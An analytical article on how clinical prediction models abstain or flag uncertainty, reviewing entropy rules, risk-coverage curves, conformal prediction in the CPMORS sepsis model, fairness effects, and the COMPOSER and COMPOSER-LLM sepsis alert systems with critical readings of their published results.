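The entropy of a predicted risk p is 0 when p is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that abstaining above an entropy threshold means abstaining within a band of probabilities. Entropy is symmetric around 50%, so the band is always centred there, which amounts to Chow's rule with both mistakes weighted equally. With a threshold of 0.72 bits, the model abstains between 20% and 80%, so it would confidently raise no alarm for a patient with a 10% risk. Lowering the threshold to 0.29 bits would extend the band down to 5%, but also up to 95%, and the model would then withhold its prediction for patients who almost certainly need help.

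### What the rule does with a flat trajectory

The cost-based rule uses only the current risk. A patient who has been at 20% for two days gets the same decision as one who rose from 3% to 20% this morning. With a flat trajectory, the model never alerts if the risk is 3% and always alerts if it is 60%, so flatness alone never triggers abstention. A trend can affect the decision only by changing the model's estimate of the current risk.

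The rule also doesn't account for earlier reviews. A patient who stays at 20% on a model that scores every 15 minutes would qualify for review 96 times a day. After the first review the clinician has information that the model lacks, so a second review an hour later is worth less, but the rule assigns both the same value. A hospital would have to add its own condition, such as requiring a new measurement before another review.

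Some newer rules consider more than one point in time. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time series Forecasting* (Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues, 2026) derives the best way to abstain when a model forecasts several future time steps at once. If the model must issue or withhold the whole forecast, it should add up the expected errors over all the steps and abstain when the sum exceeds a threshold. If it can issue part of the forecast, it should continue for as long as further steps add less expected error than a fixed allowance. A model might then forecast a patient's blood pressure for the next six hours but not for the next 24. Both rules depend on the expected error, regardless of whether the series is flat.

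Inácio and colleagues come closer to using the shape of a trajectory. They trained a second model to predict how large a forecast's error would be relative to the usual errors on the same series. Its inputs are features of the recent values, such as trend and seasonality. The system withholds a forecast if the predicted error is large. On held-out forecasts from the training datasets, the predicted and actual error rankings had correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. They were lower on new collections of series, but retraining on some of the new data improved them.

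These were monthly and quarterly series from forecasting benchmarks, and medical data could behave differently. But flat series are usually easy to forecast, so such a rule would probably abstain less often on flat trajectories than on others.

### Coverage and selective risk

An abstaining model's performance has two measures. Coverage is the share of cases on which it predicts, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Suppose a model sees 1,000 patients, abstains on 300 and is wrong about 70 of the other 700. Its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 10%. Dividing the 70 errors by all 1,000 patients would give a lower rate, 7%, but only by counting every abstention as a success.

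A model can reduce its selective risk by abstaining more, so selective risk and coverage don't mean much separately. A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between them. To draw one, researchers rank cases by the model's confidence, highest first, and calculate the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. Coverage is on the horizontal axis, and the right-hand end of the curve shows the error rate when the model never abstains.

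The curve should show the error rate falling as coverage decreases, because the model drops its least confident predictions first. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat. With a perfect ranking, a model that is wrong on 20% of cases would reach zero errors at 80% coverage. An error rate that rises as coverage decreases is a serious warning that the model is wrong more often when it is more confident. At very low coverage, the error rate is unreliable because few patients remain.

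*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* shows how a single curve of overall accuracy can mislead. In a test on gastrointestinal images with a shift in resolution, accuracy rose from 68.3% on all images to 85.2% when the model kept only its most confident 25%. Most of the gain came from normal images, where specificity rose from 84.5% to 98.5%. Sensitivity rose only from 46.1% to 61.1%, so the model still missed almost four in ten of the abnormal images it kept. For an early-warning model, where missed cases do the most harm, a curve of missed deteriorations would be more useful than one of overall errors.

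A hospital can also use the curve to set the threshold without knowing any costs. If staff can review 15% of cases, the hospital picks the point at 85% coverage and checks whether the error rate there is acceptable.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction has a model output a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. It guarantees that the set contains the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%, provided that new patients resemble those used for calibration.

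Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, used the method for CPMORS, a model that predicts whether a patient with sepsis in intensive care will die in hospital. CPMORS makes one prediction per patient, from 103 inputs collected over the first 24 hours, so it produces no trajectory. It works as follows:

1. A gradient-boosted model learns to predict death from 13,397 patients.
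2. The model scores another 3,349 patients whose outcomes are known. Each gets a nonconformity score, which is high if the model gave a low probability to what actually happened.
3. For a new patient, the program tries out each outcome. To test "death", it calculates what share of the calibration patients who died had a more extreme score than the new patient would have. This share is the p-value for death. It does the same for survival.
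4. The program keeps every outcome whose p-value is above 1 minus the confidence level.

Suppose the p-value is 0.37 for survival and 0.08 for death. At 95% confidence the cut-off is 0.05, so the set contains both outcomes. At 85% the cut-off is 0.15 and only survival remains. At 60% the cut-off is 0.40 and the set is empty.

A set with one label is a prediction. If the set contains both labels, the model cannot rule out either outcome, and CPMORS flags the patient for a clinician. Yang and colleagues interpret an empty set as a sign that the patient differs from the training data. But with two outcomes and a score based only on the predicted probability, an empty set can instead mean that the patient is borderline. At 90% confidence, the set includes death unless the predicted risk is lower than in about 90% of the calibration patients who died, and it includes survival unless the risk is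 higher than in about 90% of those who survived. When the two groups' predicted risks overlap a lot, patients in the middle get both labels. When the groups are far apart, or the confidence level is low, patients in the middle get neither. COMPOSER has a separate conformal test for unfamiliar inputs.

The two-label patients therefore fall within a band of risk, as in Chow's rule, but the tolerated error rates, rather than the costs, determine where the band begins and ends.

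CPMORS uses Mondrian conformal prediction, which applies the guarantee separately to patients who die and patients who survive. Only 16.5% of the patients died, so with a single guarantee for everyone, a model could be wrong about 60% of the deaths and still include the true outcome for 90% of all patients.

### How CPMORS performed

Yang and colleagues tested CPMORS on 4,187 other patients from the Boston hospital that supplied the training data, and on 10,362 patients from a database covering 208 US hospitals. At 90% confidence it was undecided about 29.4% of the Boston patients and 38.6% of the others. Of the patients it did decide, it was right about 85.2% in Boston and 80.8% elsewhere. The published counts at four confidence levels give a rough risk-coverage curve:

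| Confidence level | Coverage, Boston | Wrong among decided, Boston | Coverage, other hospitals | Wrong among decided, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 82.9% | 17.6% | 76.9% | 22.3% |
| 90% | 70.6% | 14.8% | 61.4% | 19.2% |
| 95% | 50.5% | 9.9% | 37.3% | 14.0% |
| 99.9% | 25.2% | 4.2% | 13.1% | 6.9% |

Errors fall as coverage falls, so the model's confidence is informative in both groups. But at a new hospital, staff would have more patients to review and still see more errors among the rest.

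The 90% guarantee applies among patients with a given outcome, so it does not mean that 90% of death predictions are right. In Boston, CPMORS predicted death alone for 758 patients, of whom 397 (52%) died. At the other hospitals, 46% of such patients died. Predictions of survival were right for 96.5% of patients in Boston and 95.0% at the other hospitals. Death predictions are wrong more often because survivors far outnumber patients who die, and false alerts on a ward arise from the same kind of imbalance.

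The drop in errors that Yang and colleagues report consists almost entirely of patients who moved from "wrong" to "undecided". They report errors in 10.5% of all Boston patients with conformal prediction and 34.6% without it. For the version without conformal prediction, they chose a cut-off that missed the same number of deaths, 77. That version wrongly predicted death for 1,011 more survivors than CPMORS did, and CPMORS was undecided about 1,012 survivors. In effect, the comparison model predicted death for every undecided patient. Whether moving these patients to "undecided" is a gain depends on how much work it takes to review them.

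Using the illustrative weights from earlier for errors and reviews, CPMORS's 77 missed deaths, 361 false predictions of death and 1,229 reviews add up to about 1,750 units, compared with about 2,140 for the version that never abstains. Abstaining gives the lower total here as long as a review counts for less than about 0.82 units, and the break-even point is almost the same at the other hospitals. This again assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes.

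Undecided patients who died were hard to tell apart from those who lived. Most of the model's 15 most important inputs did not differ significantly between the two groups, and 17.7% of the undecided patients in Boston died, close to the average for all patients. Yang and colleagues conclude that these patients need new information. A clinician who sees only the same 103 inputs may not do much better than the model. The flag was still somewhat informative for survivors, since undecided survivors in Boston spent a median of 89 hours in intensive care, compared with 55 hours for those whose survival the model predicted correctly.

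### Rapid death, persistent illness or recovery

An overlapping team applied the same method to three outcomes. Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design*, wanted to find patients who would stay ill long enough to benefit from a trial drug. They studied patients with sepsis who needed vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The model uses the first 24 hours of data to predict the next 48:

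- rapid death: the patient dies within the 48 hours (4.0% of 9,135 patients in Boston)
- persistent illness: the patient still needs vasopressors (32.1%)
- recovery: the patient comes off vasopressors and stays off them for at least a day (63.9%)

Of the three outcomes, persistent illness comes closest to describing a patient with no clear trend, and it was also the hardest to predict. Its AUROC was 0.807 in Boston and 0.696 at other hospitals, compared with 0.906 and 0.878 for rapid death.

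The team set the confidence level at 85% for recovery and 75% for the two rarer outcomes, because a higher level for the rarer outcomes would have left too many cases undecided. With these settings, the model abstained on 17.3% of 914 Boston patients and 31.1% of 3,743 patients elsewhere. Among patients with persistent illness, it abstained on 31.0% in Boston and 46.1% elsewhere.

| | Right without abstention | Right among decided patients |
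|---|---|---|
| Boston | 75.4% | 78.4% |
| Other hospitals | 64.1% | 63.9% |

By this count, abstention helped slightly in Boston and not at all elsewhere. Yang, Zhuang and colleagues report that it reduced errors at the other hospitals by 30.7%, from 1,342 to 930. But correct predictions fell by nearly the same proportion, from 2,401 to 1,649, so random abstention would have done about as well.

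With three possible outcomes, a two-label set can leave out the true one, and the published table seems to count such sets as errors rather than as undecided cases. If so, the share of undecided patients and the accuracy of the one-label predictions are both somewhat higher than reported.

A two-label set can still be useful when there are three outcomes. "Rapid death or persistent illness" rules out recovery, which could be enough to justify a closer look on the ward. At the other hospitals, 351 of the 496 patients listed with this pair (71%) turned out to be persistently ill. The true proportion is probably lower, because the 496 seem to exclude patients who got the same pair and then recovered.

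### When abstention makes performance worse

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found that abstention can lower a model's performance on the remaining cases. They trained models to recognise 25 conditions in intensive-care patients at the same Boston hospital, on 7,841 cases, each with health records and a chest X-ray. One model used only the records, another used only the X-rays, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined them. Each model abstained when the entropy of its prediction was high.

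The researchers calculated the AUROC on the remaining cases at a range of abstention thresholds and summarised the results as a "selective AUROC". Effective abstention should make this higher than the ordinary AUROC, but on average it was lower for all five models. It fell from 0.739 to 0.705 for MedFuse, the best of them, from 0.726 to 0.677 for DrFuse, and from 0.681 to 0.625 for the model that used only records.

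The averages hide large differences between conditions. These are some of the results for MedFuse:

| Condition | Share of training cases | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 8.0% | 0.856 | 0.560 |
| Shock | 18.0% | 0.820 | 0.748 |
| Septicaemia | 22.2% | 0.776 | 0.752 |
| Respiratory failure | 28.4% | 0.817 | 0.872 |
| Heart failure | 31.0% | 0.792 | 0.842 |

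The conditions that scored higher with abstention were mostly the more common ones. With MedFuse, scores were higher with abstention for all nine conditions present in more than 23% of the training cases, and lower for 15 of the 16 rarer conditions. Each condition's score with abstention was noisy, but a pattern this regular is unlikely to be chance.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to calibration that differs between patients with and without a condition. MedFuse's overall calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates, was only 2.1 percentage points, but it was 49.2 points among patients who had the condition and 8.9 among those who did not. The larger the error among patients with a condition, the worse abstention worked for that condition, and the same was true of DrFuse and MeTra. They describe the models as overconfident about rare conditions,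 keeping wrong predictions and rejecting correct ones.

The correlation is real, but it relies on the error within each class, which can be large for a rare condition even when the probabilities are right. Gastrointestinal bleeding was present in 7.1% of the training cases. A model that gave every patient a 7.1% risk would be uninformative but perfectly calibrated overall. Its predictions would still be 92.9 percentage points too low for patients with bleeding and 7.1 points too high for the others. The records-only model's errors were almost the same, at 91.6 and 6.9 points.

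The entropy rule may explain part of the failure. When only 8% of patients have a condition, most predicted risks are low, and the patients with predictions near 50% are often the ones with the highest predicted risk. An entropy rule withholds those predictions first. This leaves mostly low-risk patients and cases the model missed, which are hard to rank even with a well-calibrated model. If this happened, the suspected strokes went to a clinician, as a hospital would want, and the drop in AUROC overstates the harm. The selective score also includes extreme thresholds at which few positive cases remain.

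The researchers' remedies had mixed results. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor, left MedFuse's selective AUROC at 0.705, as expected, because scaling does not change the order in which an entropy rule withholds predictions. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the selective AUROC to 0.764, above the ordinary AUROC of 0.742, but more than doubled the overall calibration error, to 4.9 points. Across the three combined models, the gains from weighting were mostly small and rarely statistically significant.

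The task was to recognise 25 conditions during an intensive-care stay, not to predict deterioration. But deterioration on a ward is much rarer than any of those conditions, so an early-warning model with an entropy rule would probably have a worse version of the same problem.

### Gaps between patient groups

Abstention can also help some groups of patients more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays in which models were known to rely on misleading cues. As models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in the group that started lowest fell on one, rose and fell on three, and rose slowly on the last. On that last dataset, where models judged whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the cases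 raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

The medical dataset contained 156,848 chest X-rays, and the task was to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat an effusion with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then report no effusion, with high confidence, in a patient who has the fluid but no tube. Abstention cannot catch this error because the model's confidence is high. These patients may also be undiagnosed and untreated, so they have the most to gain from a correct reading.

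Jones and colleagues proved a related result about when abstention lowers accuracy. A model's margin is its confidence, counted as positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. If a group's margins have a symmetric distribution of a common shape, such as a bell curve, abstention raises the group's accuracy when the model is right about more than half of its cases and lowers it when the model is right about fewer than half. Real margins are often lopsided, and in the X-ray data the worst group's accuracy did not improve steadily with more abstention, even though it was above 50%.

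They also compared the models with a benchmark that spread abstentions evenly across groups. At each threshold, the benchmark kept the same numbers of right and wrong predictions as the model but drew them at random, without regard to group. The models did worse than this benchmark for the worst group. The groups were combinations of a label and a cue, not ethnic groups or sexes, so the results show how a gap can widen but not that it does so for any particular population on a ward.

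*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstaining when confidence is low affects small subgroups most, because the model has little data on them. Sargeant and colleagues point out that some people then get a decision made with the model's help, while others get one made by a human alone. They examined hypothetical cases of consumer credit and reoffending under UK law and concluded that such a system risks unlawful discrimination even if its threshold is formally neutral. In a hospital, this could help or harm the patients affected, since extra review may mean closer attention or a longer wait.

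The proposed remedies intervene at different stages:

- **Training.** Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error. Abstention then improved accuracy in every group, although small gaps remained on the X-rays. The method needs group labels for the training data, which hospitals do not always have.
- **The abstention rule.** *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* cites methods that balance abstentions across groups. Its own proposal is to abstain only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible predictions for a subgroup, so that a lack of data alone does not trigger an abstention.
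- **The display.** Sargeant and colleagues prefer "selective friction", in which the decision-maker always sees the prediction and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. They consider it legally safer than withholding the prediction but say that its effect on the quality of decisions is unknown.

Applying conformal prediction's guarantee to each patient group separately, as CPMORS does for each outcome, can make decisions more unequal across groups. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found in experiments with human participants that sets with equal guarantees for each group led to more unequal decisions than sets with one overall guarantee. A likely reason is that a model needs larger sets to reach 90% coverage in a group it predicts poorly, and larger sets are less useful to the person deciding. Making the sets the same size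 across groups reduced the inequality. With two outcomes, this would mean sending the same share of each group for review and accepting different error rates among the remaining patients.

A hospital can detect these gaps only if it draws a separate risk-coverage curve for each group, because the average curve can improve while one group's gets worse. These curves will be very uncertain for small groups. In a group of 200 patients with a 5% rate of deterioration, the curve for missed cases would depend on the roughly ten patients who deteriorate.

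## A sepsis model that declines to answer: COMPOSER

An abstention rule based on predicted risk misses patients whom the model scores confidently but wrongly. COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego, therefore checks its inputs before making a prediction. It compares each patient's data with stored examples and calculates a sepsis risk only if the data resemble some of them. If they don't, it labels that hour "indeterminate". Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues designed this step mainly to reduce false alarms from faulty data, missing values and unfamiliar patients (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021).

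### How COMPOSER processes an hour of data

COMPOSER makes a prediction every hour, starting two hours into an emergency visit or four hours into a stay in intensive care. It uses 34 vital signs and laboratory results, plus six background facts such as age and length of stay. For each vital sign and laboratory result, it also calculates the recent slope and the average over the previous 72 hours. When no new value has arrived, it carries the last one forward.

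The program first reduces the influence of old measurements. It rescales each variable so that 0 is the average in the training data, and then multiplies it by a weight:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × δ / 24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and α is a constant that the model learns separately for each variable. A fresh value has a weight of 1. With α = 1, its value at the start of training, the weight falls to 0.88 after 6 hours, 0.54 after 24 and 0.24 after 48. With α = 2, the weight falls to 0.54 after 6 hours and 0.04 after 24.

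Since 0 stands for the average, a value moves towards normal as it ages. If a patient's heart rate was 2 standard deviations above average yesterday and nobody has measured it since, the model uses about 1.1 (at α = 1). This partly solves the problem of copied values making a trajectory look flat, but a patient whom nobody has measured may now appear to be recovering.

Next, an encoder compresses the weighted inputs into 40 numbers, called a representation. The program compares this with two stored sets of representations from the training data, one from septic hours and one from non-septic hours. For each set it adds up the new representation's similarity to every stored example and reverses the sign:

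η = −Σ cos(h, hⱼ)

In this formula h is the new representation and hⱼ is a stored one. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so a higher η means a less typical patient. The program does the same for every stored example and calculates a p-value:

p = (number of stored examples whose η is at least as high as the new patient's) / (number of stored examples)

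Suppose the septic and non-septic sets each hold 1,000 examples. If 30 septic and 120 non-septic examples are at least as atypical as the new patient, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.12. COMPOSER rejects an input only when both p-values are 0.05 or less, so this patient gets a score. If only 40 non-septic examples were that atypical, the second p-value would be 0.04 and COMPOSER would label the hour indeterminate.

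A small neural network turns each accepted representation into a risk between 0 and 1. The risk does not depend on which set the patient matched. A borderline patient with ordinary data still gets a score, and so does a patient whose score has stayed at 0.4 all day. COMPOSER abstains on a flat trajectory only if something is wrong with the inputs, such as too many missing values.

### Which patients count as unfamiliar

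Shashikumar and colleagues selected the stored examples from the training data by how many values were missing and how wrong the model's prediction was, rather than at random. They tried different cut-offs and kept the ones that gave the best F2 score, a measure of accuracy that favours sensitivity over positive predictive value.

"Indeterminate" therefore covers more than unfamiliar patients. Patients without sepsis whose vital signs resemble sepsis may be common in the training data, but the model tends to score them too high, so the stored set may contain few of them. COMPOSER could then reject a new patient of this kind even though it was trained on many similar ones.

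The selection probably also explains why COMPOSER abstains so often. If new patients came from the same population as the stored examples, a test at the 0.05 level would reject about 5% of them against one set of examples, and COMPOSER would abstain less often than that because a patient must fail the tests against both sets. The actual rates ranged from 6.5% to 27.8%, depending on the unit and on whether the patient was septic. A hospital therefore can't use the 95% confidence level that Shashikumar and colleagues cite to predict how many cases it would have to handle without a score.

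The similarity formula adds up cosines, which amounts to comparing the patient with the average direction of the whole set. A rare form of sepsis making up less than 5% of the stored septic examples could therefore fail the test even if a few of those examples match it closely. The cosine also ignores the length of a representation, so one far longer than any stored example can pass if it points in the usual direction. How often either happens depends on the encoder.

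### Indeterminate rates in 515,720 patients

Shashikumar and colleagues used records of 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments in San Diego and at Emory University in Atlanta. They trained COMPOSER on about 93,000 of these patients and tested it on the rest, who were divided into six groups. Its AUROC in these groups ranged from 0.925 to 0.953.

| Unit | Non-septic hours labelled indeterminate | Septic hours labelled indeterminate |
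|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

COMPOSER abstained about half as often in septic hours as in non-septic ones. This was partly by design, since the F2 score favours settings that keep septic cases. Staff probably also measure sicker patients more often, so those patients' data have fewer gaps.

These rates count hours, and a patient whom COMPOSER rejects at 3 a.m. may get a score at 4 a.m. The share of septic patients whom it rejected in every septic hour matters more for safety, because these patients could not trigger an alert in time. The median share across the groups was 1.1%. COMPOSER raised at least one alert in the septic period for 90.5% to 95.6% of septic patients, so most of those it missed probably had scores that were too low. The 1.1% does not include patients whose alert came late because COMPOSER had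 rejected them in earlier hours.

Shashikumar and colleagues note that COMPOSER is not optimised for general wards, and none of the six groups came from one. Staff take fewer measurements on these wards than in intensive care, so the model might abstain more often there.

### How much of the fall in false alarms came from abstaining

In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network, a reduction of 85.5%. In the emergency department, COMPOSER produced 0.038 and the simpler network 0.172, a reduction of 77.9%. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute reductions of this size to the indeterminate label.

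The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the simpler network lacked more than the label. It had the same number of inputs and two layers of similar size, but it did not down-weight old measurements. COMPOSER's training settings also include a domain classifier, which is usually used to make a model represent data from different hospitals similarly. The description of the simpler network does not include one. Isolating the effect of abstention would require running COMPOSER with and without its rejection step.

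The published specificities allow a rough estimate of how many false positives abstention could have removed. In Emory's intensive care units, specificity was 67.0% for the simpler network and 90.7% for COMPOSER. Out of 100 non-septic hours, that makes 33 false positives for the network and about 9 for COMPOSER, which abstained on about 26. Abstention could explain the whole difference only if the simpler network got about 24 of those 26 hours wrong. If the rejected hours were no harder than the rest, abstention would have removed only 8 or 9 of the 33 false positives. The real number is probably somewhere in between.

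By this measure false positives fell by 72%, less than the 85.5% fall in the alarm rate. The two models' alarm rates may not be comparable, because only COMPOSER's seems to account for the six-hour silence that the evaluation included after each alarm. That silence would limit even a model that alarmed at every opportunity to about 0.19 alarms per hour over stays of the length seen at Emory. The simpler network's rate of 0.296 is above that limit, so it apparently leaves out the silence. COMPOSER's rate of 0.043 is about half of what its specificity implies, so it probably includes the silence.

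The positive predictive value reported for the simpler network does not fit the other figures either. About 3% of the hours in Emory's intensive care units were septic, and the evaluation aimed for a sensitivity of 80%. With a specificity of 67.0%, the formula gives:

(0.80 × 0.03) / (0.80 × 0.03 + 0.33 × 0.97) = 7%

The reported positive predictive value is 23.0%, but even a sensitivity of 100% would give only about 9%. A false-alarm rate of 0.296 over 1.88 million hours produces about 558,000 false alarms. A positive predictive value of 23.0% would then require about 167,000 true alarms, but there were only 56,637 septic hours.

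COMPOSER's value of 24.3% is close to the 21% that the formula gives. But in Emory's emergency department, the reported 13.4% is only half of the expected 27%, perhaps because the silence removed repeated true alarms. If the simpler network's real value in intensive care was about 7%, the published comparison of 24.3% with 23.0% greatly understates COMPOSER's advantage. The comparison is between whole models, so it does not show that abstaining produced that advantage.

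In intensive care in San Diego, COMPOSER had 78% fewer false alarms than Epic's commercial sepsis model. The same caution applies to this comparison, because the two models differ in almost every way.

About half of the false alarms were for patients who, within 72 hours, met at least one of six conditions, such as needing vasopressors or a ventilator, or having a suspected infection without organ failure. These alarms may still have been useful to clinicians, although they misidentified the problem as sepsis.

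### What staff should do with an indeterminate case

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. Gabriel Wardi, one of the developers, told Physician's Weekly that the indeterminate label is like a physician saying "I'm not sure" and waiting for more data. That analogy fits a patient whose blood results are still missing better than one with complete data and an unusual illness.

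The published rates allow a rough estimate of the risk in Emory's intensive care units, where about 3% of all hours were septic. COMPOSER rejected about 13% of septic hours and 26% of non-septic ones, so about 1.5% of the indeterminate hours were septic, compared with 0.9% of hours with a score below the threshold. An abstention by COMPOSER is therefore mildly reassuring on average, but less so than a low score. An abstention unrelated to the outcome would not change the estimated risk. The difference between 1.5% and 0.9% is too small to justify an urgent response to every indeterminate hour, and staff could not provide one because about a quarter of all hours were indeterminate.

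This is a good reason to divide indeterminate cases by whether the underlying risk score is high or low and whether many or few values are missing, as Shashikumar and colleagues propose. Their example of a response is ordering more laboratory tests. That would suit patients with many missing values, especially if the underlying score is high. For a patient with complete data and a high score, a clinician's assessment seems more useful than another blood test.

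COMPOSER withholds the high scores because they are often wrong. Displaying them, like adding any category that prompts a response, will bring back some of the false alarms that abstaining removed. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that a low score with many missing values can instead create false confidence about a patient without obvious signs of sepsis. Requesting the missing measurements would address that risk directly.

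They also suggest tracking the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate cases and retuning the model when that rate changes. A sudden rise could mean that a laboratory has changed its reporting or that a new kind of patient is arriving, and the hospital's data team could investigate without interrupting nurses.

San Diego's emergency departments began using COMPOSER in December 2022. In a before-and-after study, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) linked its introduction to a 17% relative fall in sepsis deaths. The nurses' alert fired only when the score exceeded the threshold, and the study describes no separate message for indeterminate cases. A nurse therefore probably saw no difference between a patient with a low score and one with no score.

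### Adding clinical notes to scores near the threshold

COMPOSER-LLM, a later version, handles patients whose data are familiar but whose scores are near the action threshold. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it uses a large language model to extract information from clinical notes. The original COMPOSER uses only structured data such as measurements, so the notes may add new information, such as a doctor's suspicion of a urinary infection.

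The older system alerted at a score of 0.6. COMPOSER-LLM has two thresholds. It stays silent below 0.5 and alerts from 0.75 upwards whatever the notes contain. Between the two, it works as follows:

1. The program divides the patient's notes into overlapping passages and, for each of about 50 signs and symptoms, retrieves the five most relevant ones.
2. The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, answers whether the sign is present. It does so three times, and the program keeps the majority answer.
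3. A calculator uses the signs to rank 19 conditions by likelihood. One is severe sepsis, and the other 18 can look like it, such as heart failure, pancreatitis and a blood clot in the lung.
4. The system alerts if severe sepsis is among the top five conditions and the language model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The calculator applies Bayes' rule to each condition D:

P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(signs | D) / P(signs)

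The calculator obtains P(signs | D) by multiplying the separate probabilities of the signs, which assumes that the signs are independent given the condition. Real signs are not independent in this way. For example, fever and a fast pulse often occur together, so the calculator can count the same evidence twice.

The separate probabilities are also not clinical frequencies. Shashikumar and colleagues tuned them for performance on data from September 2023, so the result is better understood as a tuned score than as a probability. In a simpler version that assesses only sepsis, the probabilities include a 90% chance of a positive blood culture in sepsis but a 5% chance of a fast heart rate, which is a common sign of sepsis.

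COMPOSER-LLM ends with either an alert or no alert for every patient, so it does not abstain or defer. It resolves uncertainty by adding information, as Yang and colleagues recommended for patients whose CPMORS predictions were uncertain. That could help with a patient whose score has stayed at 0.6 all afternoon, because a new note or scan report might settle the question, while another hour of similar vital signs would add little. If the notes have not changed, rereading them should give much the same answer. COMPOSER-LLM also does nothing more for indeterminate patients, because they have no score to place between the thresholds.

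### Results before live use

Shashikumar and colleagues tested the system on emergency patients from October to December 2023, and then on 754 encounters in May and June 2024 as the data arrived. The 2024 test ran in silent mode, so staff did not see the alerts. Patients developed sepsis in 139 of these 754 encounters.

| Test | System | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per patient-hour |
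|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | COMPOSER alone | 72.9% | 22.6% | 0.037 |
| Late 2023 | With notes, sepsis only | 72.1% | 31.9% | 0.021 |
| Late 2023 | With notes, all 19 conditions | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |
| Mid-2024 | COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| Mid-2024 | With notes, sepsis only | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.020 |
| Mid-2024 | With notes, all 19 conditions | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |

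In the 2024 test, COMPOSER alone and COMPOSER-LLM each caught about 98 of the 139 septic patients. Based on the published percentages, COMPOSER alone raised about 294 false alerts and COMPOSER-LLM about 70. The two may not have caught all the same patients, because COMPOSER-LLM can catch some with scores between 0.5 and 0.6, whom the older threshold missed, and miss others with scores between 0.6 and 0.75 whose notes do not support sepsis.

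The evaluation probably makes the full system look better than it is, because it counted correct and false alerts by different rules. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if severe sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. The live system alerts whenever severe sepsis is in the top five. If severe sepsis ranked third for a patient without sepsis, staff would get a false alert that the evaluation did not count, so they would see more false alerts than the 58.2% figure indicates.

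This rule does not affect the sepsis-only version, which has no ranking, so that version's rise from 25.1% to 36.3% is the safer estimate of what the notes add. In *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, Shashikumar and Nemati got almost the same value, 36.6%, with Llama-3 8B, a much smaller language model.

The sensitivities are too high for a different reason. The tests included only patients whose COMPOSER score exceeded 0.5 at least once, so they left out every septic patient whose score never did. This does not bias the comparison between the systems, because none of them would have alerted for those patients.

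The upper threshold strongly affects the balance between missed cases and false alerts. *Supplementary Material for COMPOSER-LLM* gives results for the late-2023 patients with the lower threshold fixed at 0.5:

| Scores for which the system uses the notes | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 82.5% | 24.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.65 | 78.4% | 30.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 73.9% | 38.4% |
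| 0.5 to 0.75 | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 65.1% | 64.5% |

With the narrowest band, the system caught almost 10 percentage points more septic patients than COMPOSER alone, with a slightly higher positive predictive value. A hospital more concerned about missed sepsis than false alerts might prefer that setting. Shashikumar and colleagues used a band of 0.5 to 0.75 because COMPOSER's positive predictive value was low and almost constant across that range, so a higher score within it added little information.

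Asking the language model, Mixtral, directly whether a patient had sepsis worked much worse, with a sensitivity of 34.4% and a positive predictive value of 35.1%. Mixtral dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so this result is a poor guide to their performance.

The extraction step also makes mistakes. In one patient described by Shashikumar and Nemati, Mixtral found neither low blood pressure nor a fast pulse, but then listed both among its reasons for reporting organ dysfunction. Llama-3 found no organ dysfunction in the same patient. Such contradictions may be uncommon, since two of the researchers checked the language model's output for 50 patients and saw no significant fabrication. Repeating each question three times helps only when the errors vary between runs.

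### The review of false alerts

Two physicians reviewed the records of 50 patients for whom COMPOSER-LLM had raised a false alert, and agreed that 31 (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. In the blog post *COMPOSER-LLM*, the developers count these alerts as useful and calculate an "effective" positive predictive value above 80%.

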